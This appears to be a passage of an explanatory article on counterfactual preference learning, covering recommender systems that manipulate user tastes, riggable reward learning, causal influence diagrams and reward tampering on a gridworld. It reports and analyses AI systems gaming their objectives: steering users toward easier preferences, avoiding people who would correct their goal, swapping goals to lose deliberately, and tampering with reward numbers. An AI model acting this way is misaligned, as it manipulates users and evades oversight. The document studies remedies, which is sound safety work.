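# Counterfactual preference learning: scoring an AI system by what its user would have preferred without its influence

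## Why a learning system can gain from changing what its user wants

Counterfactual preference learning is a family of methods for AI systems that learn what a person wants while also influencing that person. A news feed, for example, estimates a reader's tastes from clicks, and the items it shows can alter those tastes. A feed scored on how well it satisfies the reader's current wants can score higher by shifting the reader towards wants that are easier to satisfy. Counterfactual methods remove some or all of that gain by scoring the system against the preferences the user would have had if the system had followed some fixed, harmless course of action.

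### Reward, policy and preference model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. A reward function, the rule that gives a number to each outcome, gives 1 point when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's policy is its rule for what to do at each temperature, such as "heater on below 70". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Training makes the actions that led to more points more frequent, and after many rounds the thermostat learns a sensible rule.

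Nobody can write down a reward function for "a good answer" or "an evening's reading worth having". Developers instead collect people's judgements, often about which of two outputs they prefer, and fit a preference model to them. This learned estimate of what people value supplies the reward. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In its standard form, as Lambert describes it, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. A system trained this way cannot earn more reward later by changing the user now, but a feed or chatbot rewarded over many exchanges with the same person can.

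The thermostat also cannot change its own target, whereas a person's preferences do change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing training methods mostly treat preferences as fixed. Recommender systems built on reinforcement learning usually take clicks or other engagement as the reward for each step, and each click reflects what the user prefers at that step. This real-time scoring can reward influence, because training exploits regularities in the system's surroundings, including how the user's tastes respond to what the system does.

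In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. Over any period longer than two steps, the system scores highest by always showing him conspiracy theories. In another example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may score better by soothing her worries about her health until she is content with her fast food than by reminding her for years to eat well. Asking Alice at the end whether the assistant served her well would not reveal the problem.

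### A feed with two kinds of item

In this invented example, a feed shows a reader either analysis or outrage clips each day for ten days. The reader initially values a day of analysis at 5 and a day of clips at 2. One day of clips permanently changes these values to 1 for analysis and 8 for clips.

| What the feed shows | Real-time scoring | Scoring by counterfactual preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
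| Analysis on all ten days | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Clips on all ten days | 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 | 10 × 2 = 20 |

Under real-time scoring, the clips score 3 points less than analysis on the first day and 3 points more on every later day. The two plans are tied after two days, and the clips are ahead from the third day on. Each day of analysis before the switch lowers the total by 3 points, so the best plan shows clips from the start.

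The 74 is accurate, because by the second day the reader really does value clips at 8. A more accurate model of the reader's current tastes would therefore not solve the problem. The right-hand column instead uses the tastes the reader would have under a baseline policy (the harmless behaviour that defines the comparison world). That policy leaves tastes alone, so the values stay at 5 and 2 whatever the feed actually does. Ten days of clips then score 20, and the feed gains nothing by making the switch.

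The result depends on the length of time over which the system adds up its score. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that no recommender can addict a user in one step, while one that optimises over many steps could get there gradually. They add that large platforms seemed to be considering a move to long-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. In the invented feed, a system that looked only one day ahead would choose analysis, 5 against 2. (Short horizons bring problems of their own: a headline that provokes anger can pay off within a single step.)

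### Influence, incentive, manipulation

Discussions of such systems often confuse three things. The first is influence, which is any effect on the user, wanted or not. Almost every system that interacts with people influences them, and many are useful because they do. For example, software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be pointless if it had no effect on what students learned.

A system has an incentive to influence its user when doing so can raise its score. It may never act on that incentive, because it saw too little data, trained too briefly, lacks the capacity or got stuck on a mediocre policy. A system can also influence the user without having an incentive to. For example, an editor who filled the invented feed with clips on a whim would change the reader's tastes as much as a feed trained to earn the 74 points.

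Manipulation is narrower than influence and has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues group the proposed definitions under four criteria: incentive (in the sense just given), intent, covertness and harm. The last three are each hard to measure.

On this account, a system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The definition does not depend on consciousness, and it distinguishes a systematic pattern from a one-off accident. Some formal definitions require access to the system's own model of the world, which in a language model is implicit and hard to extract. A more practical test, adapted from work by Kenton and colleagues, is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether the system adapts. For the invented feed, this would mean retraining it on a simulated reader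 whose tastes the clips cannot change. If the retrained feed drops the clips, the original feed was showing them because of their effect on taste.

**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if those people meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they don't. They also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since one can also manipulate with the truth, for example by telling a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes. Covertness is hard to measure because users may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed them nudges them towards saying yes.

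Later work differs on how much the definition of manipulation should depend on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes it central, saying that an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness to law, accepts covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it can backfire. The warning seems right for feeds, because a platform could announce on its front page that it optimises for engagement and its system could still earn the 74 points.

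Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms people if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. This requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The person's starting state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good. A news feed, for example, should update its readers' beliefs. Some manipulation may even be benign. Changing the default on an organ donor form affects how many people register, because of inertia, and people disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

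Counterfactual preference learning addresses only the first criterion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of manipulative behaviour in practice, so those incentives are worth addressing. But they also describe language models that pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, and changing how a designer scores later behaviour does not by itself remove those habits.

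### Three envelopes

A system usually learns its goal first and pursues it afterwards. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that do both at once. They observe that such a system can treat human feedback as something to optimise, because it can change its own goal if it can influence the human. They trace the counterfactual remedy to earlier work by Armstrong and by Tom Everitt, and explain it with three instructions that somebody might give a newly built system about a reward function written on paper in an envelope.

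- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago. If the system follows the instruction properly, its goal is a settled fact. It can find out what the paper says and can do nothing to alter it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour's time. Now the system can write the paper itself, and will do best by writing something easy. They call a process riggable when the system can steer its expected result in this way.
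- Maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still scribble on the paper, but its scribbles carry no information about what would otherwise have been there. The process is uninfluenceable again.

Real-time scoring uses preferences that the system can still influence, so the system can gain by changing them. Scoring by the preferences the user had before the system began to act prevents this, but ignores anything the user has since learned or reconsidered. Counterfactual scoring uses the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence, which allows for learning and reflection. Nobody can observe these preferences, so someone has to infer them. The next section describes the formal construction that Armstrong and colleagues give for doing so.

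### What every version needs

Every version of the method needs a baseline policy, a way to estimate the preferences the user would have under it, and a rule for scoring the system's actual behaviour by those preferences. All three were given in the invented feed example, but in practice each involves a choice that people can dispute.

To program the baseline, a designer has to specify what "the absence of the recommender" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list random recommendations, a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, and no platform at all. The same person would end up with different tastes under each of these, and some might leave that person more polarised than the system under test would. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a default action, which the designer also has to choose.

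It is difficult to estimate what a user would have preferred without the system's influence, because the user lives through only one course of events. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes learning from data how preferences shift under different recommendation policies, so that designers can predict a new policy's effect before deploying it. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. There is no ground truth for preferences, as the paper acknowledges, so one can check only whether the model predicts behaviour.

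Scoring rules differ mainly in how they use the estimate. Some score the system's actions directly by the counterfactual preferences, as in the table above. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* keeps the ordinary score and subtracts a penalty when shifts in the user's preferences differ from those the designers have classed as safe.

The choice of baseline matters even when everybody agrees on the reader's starting tastes, as a small change to the invented feed shows. Suppose the reader would have tired of analysis without seeing a single clip, and from the sixth day on would have valued analysis at 1 and clips at 4. By counterfactual preferences, five days of analysis followed by five of clips then earn 25 + 20 = 45, while analysis throughout earns 25 + 5 = 30. By the original preferences the order reverses, with 35 for the mixed plan and 50 for analysis.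 Counterfactual scoring takes account of a change of mind that would have happened anyway, while scoring by original preferences uses the reader's day-one tastes throughout. Neither method settles what a system should do for a user whose tastes an earlier system has already changed, which a later section discusses.

The word "counterfactual" has several other uses in preference learning, none of which concerns users whose wants a system can change. It can refer to altered training examples, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery, while keeping the rest about the same. Preference models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the resulting pairs, and further training on examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse reduced this to 32.5%.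 *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses altered answers for a similar purpose, and adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the model which features to ignore. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use the word for the verdict a person would have given on a pair of answers they never saw. *CRED* (2026) works out what behaviour would follow if each of several candidate reward functions were the true one, and uses the differences to choose the most informative question to ask a human.

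### How to read a causal influence diagram

The invented feed gained through a chain of effects, in which its choice changed the user's taste and that taste changed its score. Causal influence diagrams show such chains, and much of the work in later sections relies on them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines them as graphs with three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for what the system chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for the score that training pushes up. Structure nodes stand for other relevant variables, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means that the first node directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can observe the variable the arrow comes from when it decides.

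One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a point per click. The decision is which posts to show. Clicks depend on the posts and on the opinions the reader holds by then, and those later opinions depend partly on the posts. So there are two routes from the decision to the score:

- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks

By their theorem, a diagram with a single decision permits a control incentive over a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. Such a path follows the arrows forwards only. The reader's later opinions lie on one, so the system may have an incentive to control them. The system would also score higher if the reader's initial opinions led to more clicks, but it has no incentive to control those opinions because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

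A diagram can permit a control incentive that the system does not have. If the path is missing, there is no incentive whatever the numbers, but if it is present, some numbers consistent with the diagram produce an incentive and others may not. For example, clips might happen to leave tastes exactly as they were, even though the diagram has an arrow from posts to taste. Under the definition behind the theorem, the system has a control incentive on X if the expected score of the best policy changes when X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision. In the invented feed, with the whole ten-day plan treated as one decision, the best plan under real-time scoring is clips throughout, which scores 74. If the reader saw the same clips but had the tastes that ten days of analysis would have left, the score would be 20, so the 54-point difference comes from the change in taste.

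That 20 is also the entry for clips in the right-hand column of the table, because counterfactual scoring uses the hypothetical score from the definition as the system's actual score, with the baseline as the "other decision". In the diagram, this replaces the arrow from the reader's real tastes to the score with an arrow from a new node, the reader's tastes under the baseline. No arrow runs from the decision to the new node.

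Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. Drawing one requires knowing what affects what. The graph alone doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, and it is poorly suited to causal relations that change over time. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the nodes should be, since a person's beliefs and preferences are not neatly separate.

The test also leaves out side-effects. Under its definition, a system has no control incentive over a variable that doesn't affect its score, even if an optimal policy can change that variable predictably. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system trained to have no incentive over some part of a person's state may still affect it systematically while pursuing something else. Suppose ten days of analysis also made the invented reader more pessimistic. Analysis would still score higher under counterfactual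 scoring, 50 to 20, so the feed would make the reader more pessimistic even though the pessimism itself would not raise its score.

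## The child asking for career advice

Armstrong sketched the counterfactual remedy in an online post in 2017. In the same year, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked it out for a robot that serves drinks. Their paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collects ways of changing a system's reward so that the system gains nothing by making some event more or less likely. The robot first works at the door of a concert, where it can give an arriving guest an over-18 wristband, refuse one, or check the guest's ID. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot loses a point for checking ID. It also loses a point for a wrong decision about a wristband if a human catches the mistake, which happens 1% of the time. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving a guest who has a wristband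 and loses a point for serving one who doesn't.

The best policy is to go by looks if only the door counts, and by wristbands if only the bar counts. If both count, the best policy is to give every guest a wristband, because a wristband turns a guest into a customer. This earns 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.5 for going by looks at the door.

The remedy replaces the real wristband in the bar reward with a hypothetical one. The robot now gains a point for serving a guest who would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. That depends only on the guest's age, so handing out extra wristbands no longer raises the score, and the best policy is to give wristbands and drinks to the guests the robot believes are adults. The baseline policy here, checking every ID, would score poorly, with an average of −1, but the robot doesn't have to follow it, because the baseline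 only serves to define who should get a drink.

### Banker or doctor

In the wristband case, the designer knows which fact the reward should depend on. Armstrong and colleagues treat the general case, in which a system learns its whole goal from what it observes and it may be unclear whether any fact determines what that goal should be. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the child adopts the first answer it gets. Banking is the easier goal to do well at, so a child who adopts it scores 10, while one who adopts the medical goal scores 1.

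A history, h, is the complete record of what a system did and observed. The child has four possible histories, because it can ask the mother or the father and hear "banker" or "doctor". A reward-learning process, ρ, is any rule that assigns a probability, P(R | h, ρ), to each candidate reward function R once the history is complete. The child's rule assigns probability 1 to the banking goal whenever the history contains "banker". The system's score is the reward for the history under the learned goal, so a policy can raise the score by doing better at a goal or by leading the system to learn an easier one.

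This definition is very loose. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a summary of the work by one of its authors, notes that it even covers a system that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it back. The other definitions cover only processes that deserve to be called learning. They depend on the child's prior, which is the set of probabilities the child initially assigns to the parents' possible answers.

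| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |

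With the first prior, the child picks its career by picking a parent. It asks the mother and scores 10.

A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, the average reward function that the system can expect to end up with is the same under every policy. (An even average of the two careers' reward functions adds half of one to half of the other.) Ordinary learning has this property. Suppose the goal depends on how a tossed coin has landed. A system that looks at the coin becomes certain of heads half the time and of tails half the time, so looking doesn't change the average. Turning the coin to heads by hand does change it. With the second and third priors, the child can't change the average, because it has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks.

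Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. It requires a rule, η, that assigns a goal (or probabilities over goals) to each way the world might be, so that all the learning consists in finding out which world one is in. In symbols, with μ for a possible world and ξ for the prior,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The third prior passes because the parents either both favour banking or both favour medicine, and asking one of them reveals which. The second prior fails because it allows a world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of the banking goal while this world is still possible, so banking must be the right goal in it. If the child instead hears "doctor" from the father, the same reasoning makes medicine the right goal in that world, and no rule η can satisfy both requirements.

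The researcher Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested describing the two properties in the language of medical trials. A process is unriggable if the system's decision has no effect on the goal on average, and uninfluenceable if it has no effect in any individual case. With the second prior, asking the mother instead of the father changes the goal from doctor to banker in one possible world and from banker to doctor in another, and the two effects cancel.

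### Losing at chess on purpose

A system can exploit effects that cancel on average. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the system plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the system can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal becomes for the other side to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable.

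The best policy is still to swap, because a system that has swapped always plays the side it wants to lose, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. For example, a player who wins two games in five would score 0.4 on average without the swap and close to 1 with it. The swap leaves the average goal unchanged but changes which goal goes with which side, and the definition of unriggable doesn't account for that.

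Processes that are unriggable but influenceable are also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) considers a case where the child finds one parent's diary before asking either parent. If, under the second prior, the father's diary raises the chance that he will say "doctor" from 1/2 to 9/10, asking him now has an expected score of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, while asking the mother still has one of 5.5. The process has become riggable, even though the child has only learned something true about its father. Under the third prior, a diary would not make the process riggable, because evidence about one parent is equally evidence about the other. Most real systems take in new information all the time, so unriggability is of little use if the next piece of evidence can remove it.

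### The partial converse

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because its average goal depends only on the system's beliefs about the world, and no policy can shift those beliefs in a chosen direction on average. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of worlds, that matches it on the probability of every observation and the average goal for every complete history. Any policy has the same expected score under both, so the best behaviour is also the same.

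The 2021 post on the diary explains the idea with a ghost. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. This leaves only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the child's process is uninfluenceable. But the child is as likely to hear each answer from each parent as it was under the second prior, so it could never tell the two situations apart.

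One can also keep the original four worlds and look for goals to attach to them. One solution from the proof is this:

- Both parents say "banker": one and a half times the banking goal, minus half the medical goal.
- Both say "doctor": one and a half times the medical goal, minus half the banking goal.
- The parents disagree: half of each.

After the mother says "banker", the first of these worlds and one of the worlds with disagreement are still possible and equally likely. Averaging their goals gives the banking goal, as the original process requires. But neither parent recommended one and a half times the banking goal minus half the medical goal. The weights are just numbers that give the right averages, and others work equally well. For example, we could attach twice the banking goal to the first world, twice the medical goal to the second and zero to the rest.

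Suppose the parents write down their answers in advance, and the child learns both answers after choosing whom to ask. The child then knows exactly which world it is in, so averaging over several worlds no longer works. The proof handles this case by adding twelve impossible worlds, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The effects of these added worlds cancel out, so the child's predictions stay correct.

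The property is therefore less reassuring than the name "uninfluenceable" suggests. The chess process is unriggable, so the theorem applies to it too, and some uninfluenceable process has exactly the same best policy, which is to swap the goals and lose on purpose. That uninfluenceable process includes worlds in which the swap changes how the coin lands. A designer who relies on the property for protection therefore has to check that the worlds in the model could exist.

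### Giving up points under every goal

A riggable process can also lead the child to choose an option that is worse whichever goal is right. Under the first prior, the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now loses one point under both goals. A child who asks her ends up with the banking goal and scores 9, while a child who asks the father ends up with the medical goal and scores 1, so the best policy is still to ask the mother. But asking the father scores one point higher under either goal (10 rather than 9 under the banking goal, and 1 rather than 0 under the medical goal).

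Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Policy A does this relative to policy B if every outcome A can lead to is worse than every outcome B can lead to, by every goal the process could settle on. They prove (Proposition 6) that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this. If B is better than A by every goal, it is also better by any average of those goals. Under an unriggable process the average goal is the same for both policies, so B would score higher and A would not be the best.

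By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its goals so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling changes only the reward each goal gives, not the learning. The proof constructs suitable rewards, and the example of the parents can illustrate how. Suppose the banking goal gives a reward of 1 if the child asked the mother and 2 if it asked the father, while the medical goal gives −1 and 0 for the same choices. Both goals now give one more point for asking the father. But asking the mother leads to the banking goal and a reward of 1, while asking the father leads to the medical goal and a reward of 0, so the best policy is to ask the mother.

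The theorem guarantees only that some such scores exist, and a riggable process with other scores may work perfectly well. For example, with the original scores of 10 and 1 and no penalty, the child loses nothing under either goal by asking the mother.

### Building the counterfactual goal

The counterfactual construction turns any reward-learning process into an uninfluenceable one. It takes the original process ρ, a baseline policy π and a prior over possible worlds, and proceeds in four steps.

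1. Take one possible world μ and work out how likely each complete history would be there if the system followed the baseline: P(h | π, μ).
2. For each of those histories, look up the goal that the original process would have settled on: P(R | h, ρ).
3. Multiply the two and add up over all histories. The result is the counterfactual goal for that world:
   P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).
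4. Repeat this for every world. While the system acts, use what it observes to update the probabilities of the worlds, and average their goals accordingly.

The first three steps don't use the system's actual policy. What the system actually does and sees is used only in the fourth step, as evidence about which world it is in. The construction therefore supplies a rule η of the kind that the definition of uninfluenceable requires, whatever the original process was like.

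If the child's baseline is to ask the mother, the counterfactual goal is banking in the two worlds where she would say "banker" and medicine in the other two. With the first prior, the child knows its goal before asking anyone. With the second, it has to find out what the mother thinks, and the father's answer doesn't help because it gives no information about hers. With the third, the father's answer is as useful as the mother's because the two always agree. If the baseline were instead to ask a parent chosen by coin toss, the counterfactual goal would be an even mix of both careers in any world where the parents disagree.

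The construction also deals with the chess game. If the baseline is to leave the goals alone, heads means "white wins" whether or not the system presses the swap, and the best policy is to play to win.

### Two parents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a gridworld, a simulated board, here four squares wide and three high, on which an agent moves one square at a time. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother stands two squares east of it. A pile of money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banking goal, and the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the medical goal. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent asks a parent by moving onto that parent's square, and the first answer determines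 its goal. Until it asks, its goal is an even mix of the two.

They trained agents by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total score to expect from each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. The 36 situations combine twelve squares with three states of belief about the goal. The standard agent used the original learning process, and the counterfactual agent used the version with a baseline of walking east to the mother. They ran each set-up 1,000 times and took the mother's answer as the correct goal throughout. The scores below are for the best policies.

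| Prior | What the standard agent does | Its score by the goal it has learned | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
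| Parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks two squares to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then two squares back. It makes this detour because the process moves to the banking goal only when her answer is in the history. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The direct route is better under both goals, so the detour sacrifices reward with certainty, and the example doesn't need unusual reward values to show this.

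The second row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a system to consult people. Both parents would say "doctor", and the standard agent's prior already contains that fact. But asking would leave the agent with a goal worth at most 1 point, while not asking lets it count half of the 10 points for the money. So it never asks, and under the goal that both parents would have given it, it earns no points and is penalized for one step.

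In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. This is harmless when the parents agree, but when they disagree the agent pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother, which scores 5.0 on average, only slightly better than the 4.9 for taking the money without asking. If the penalty per step were above 0.125, the counterfactual agent would also do best by taking the money without asking. The construction removes the gain from steering an answer, but the scores still determine how much effort an answer is worth.

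One can work out all these figures by hand. The training runs add some evidence that ordinary trial and error finds these policies, including the evasive one, although learning was slow in the third case.

### If the father is right

Armstrong and colleagues define the mother's answer as correct in this experiment, and the counterfactual agent's baseline is to ask the mother, so that agent could hardly do worse than the standard one. If the father had been the authority and the baseline had been to ask him, the standard agent in the third row would have been right all along, with a true score of 5.2, the same as the counterfactual agent's. In the first row, the standard agent's trip to the mother would have lowered its true score. The right goal would have been medicine, by which it scores −0.5, while an agent that went straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. The second and fourth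 rows would be the same under either authority because the parents agree in both.

A badly chosen baseline can also bring back the original fault. Suppose the baseline were to walk north and take the money. Nobody would then have asked a parent, so the counterfactual goal would be the even mix of banking and medicine in every world. The process would be uninfluenceable, but its best policy would be to take the money and ignore both parents, even when both would say "doctor". The wristband robot's baseline works because checking every ID would have revealed the relevant fact. A baseline of "do nothing" may reveal no facts at all if the people concerned speak only when asked.

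The counterfactual agent also relies on the accurate prior that the experiment gives it, so when the mother's answer is certain, the agent knows it without asking. Armstrong and colleagues assume throughout that the agent knows the relevant probabilities. A system with mistaken beliefs about the mother would pursue the wrong goal, even though it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone.

A process can pass the formal test and still learn something its designers didn't want. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the old puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and has a system ask them whether people prefer cake or death. Believing a guard picked at random is a proper learning process, because the answer depends on facts outside the system's control, but the answer is a lie half the time. Investigating until the system is 99% sure which guard is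 honest, and then believing that guard, is more careful but riggable. If the system is 98% sure, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and could score more by pursuing death, its best policy is to stop investigating.

A critic who has written on counterfactual planning raised a different problem in a comment on the same post. If the system's goal is fixed in advance as the amount that its human teacher smiles, no action can change that goal, so the process is unriggable and even uninfluenceable. But the system can still score higher by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The definitions concern only how the goal is chosen, and they don't exclude goals that reward changing somebody's mind. This seems to me the more serious gap for preference learning, because many things people want from a system are states of their own minds, such as being entertained or reassured.

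Armstrong and colleagues concede two further limits. The first is that the designer must define the terms of the counterfactual before the system starts. If the goal is what the mother would have said if asked, the designer must specify "asking" and "parent" in terms that pick out the right things in the world, which can be done in a gridworld by marking a square.

The other limit is that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, they write, because whatever affects those modifications also affects the goal. They hope for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to change. Armstrong and O'Rourke had met the same problem with the wristbands, since people can't use a counterfactual event to control the system through what they actually do. If the mother would have said "banker" on the first day but comes to regret it a week later, the counterfactual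 child still pursues banking, because her change of mind isn't part of the baseline. The next section discusses a user who corrects the goal along the way.

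## Rocks and diamonds: the reward function that would have been

A user who sees a system pursuing the wrong goal can correct it, so a system that scores well under that goal can gain by avoiding the user. Everitt and Hutter (2019) study this situation on a simulated board in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they later revised with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna and published in a journal under the same title. In reward tampering, a system alters the rule that produces its reward instead of exploiting a mistake in that rule. In a post about the work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter mention a bug in some Super Mario games that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A player could in principle use it to redefine the score.

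On the board, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and at each step it earns points for whatever lies in a goal area. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, determine the points:

reward = (diamond number × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock number × rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, but the two reward numbers start with the wrong signs, so the agent gains a point for a rock and loses one for a diamond. If the agent steps onto the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own square, and the agent flips the number's sign by standing on it.

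| In the goal area | Points per step at the start | After the agent flips the diamond number | After the user's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One rock | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| One of each | 0 | +2 | 0 |

A standard agent does best by making both numbers positive, avoiding the user, and collecting both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the implemented reward function, given by the current values of the two numbers, from the intended one, which is what the user has in mind. In preference learning, the implemented reward function corresponds to the current preference model, and the visit to the user corresponds to a round of feedback.

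### Scoring the real board by a hypothetical correction

The baseline policy on this board is to walk to the user and stay there. The counterfactual agent is scored by the reward function that would have been in force had the agent followed that policy. The agent has already explored the board and knows what happens on the user's square. It evaluates any plan in three steps.

1. Predict the real future under the plan, including where the rocks and diamonds will end up and how the two numbers will change.
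2. Use that whole sequence to infer what the user intends, and from this work out what the two numbers would have been at each step under the baseline.
3. Add up the points for the real positions of the rocks and diamonds, using the hypothetical numbers.

Suppose the agent plans to flip the diamond number and push one diamond and one rock into the goal area. The real numbers would then both be +1. But under the baseline the user would have set the rock number to −1, so the plan earns 0 points per step. Pushing in only the diamond earns 1 point per step, and the agent gains nothing by flipping either number.

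The paper's appendix turns these steps into a Monte Carlo algorithm, which estimates an average by random sampling. For each possible policy, the algorithm draws one possible future. It then draws an intended reward function, favouring those that fit both the past and this imagined future. From that intention it draws the series of reward functions that the user would have produced under the baseline, starting from the original position. The value of the policy π in this draw is

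V(π) = Σ R(S_i; Θ̃_i), summed over the remaining steps i,

where S_i is the real state of the board at step i and Θ̃_i is the reward function that would have been in force at that step. (The tilde marks a hypothetical quantity.) After many draws the agent averages the results, picks the best policy, and takes that policy's next action.

The order of the draws matters. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether the user prefers rocks or diamonds. If the agent visits the user in an imagined future and sees the diamond number go up, the algorithm will tend to draw "diamonds" as the intention, and a policy that responds by fetching diamonds scores well. If the algorithm instead drew the intention from today's evidence alone, learning the user's preference would appear worthless.

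The formula also scores each real state with the hypothetical reward function for the same moment. If the baseline needed ten steps to reach the user, that function would still be wrong for about the first ten steps, and the agent would earn points for rocks during those steps. The 2019 version of the method instead fits a single reward function to all the feedback the baseline would have produced and applies it to every step. This is better for correcting a mistake, because it removes the early reward for rocks. The step-by-step version is better for tastes that would have changed anyway, such as those of the reader who tires of analysis after five days.

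### The twin network

The causal influence diagram for this agent is a twin network, a form that Everitt and Hutter take from Balke and Pearl (1994). It contains two copies of the board. In the first, which represents the real board, arrows run from each action to the next state and to the next implemented reward function, and the agent can observe both before it acts again. In the second, the baseline policy chooses the actions. The two copies share whatever no action can affect, including the starting position and the user's intentions. Each score has one arrow coming from the real state and one from the reward function in the second copy.

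No arrow leads from a real action into the second copy. A real action can still change the real reward function, but that change can affect the score only through the agent's own later actions. The real reward function can therefore help the agent only by giving it information. Claim 5 of the revised paper states this formally. Under three assumptions, the only reason a counterfactual agent may have to influence the implemented reward function is to make it more informative about what it would have been under the baseline.

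The algorithm is less exact than the diagram in that it carries over only the starting position and the inferred intention from the real world to the hypothetical one, and samples everything else again. If a user made a harsh correction because they slept badly, the user sampled under the baseline might have slept well. The experiments on real feeds bear on whether data can be used to determine what a particular person would have done.

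### How a person's tastes break the assumptions

The three assumptions behind Claim 5 are that certain arrows are missing from the diagram. They are plausible for a pair of numbers that only the agent uses, but none of them is plausible for a person's preferences.

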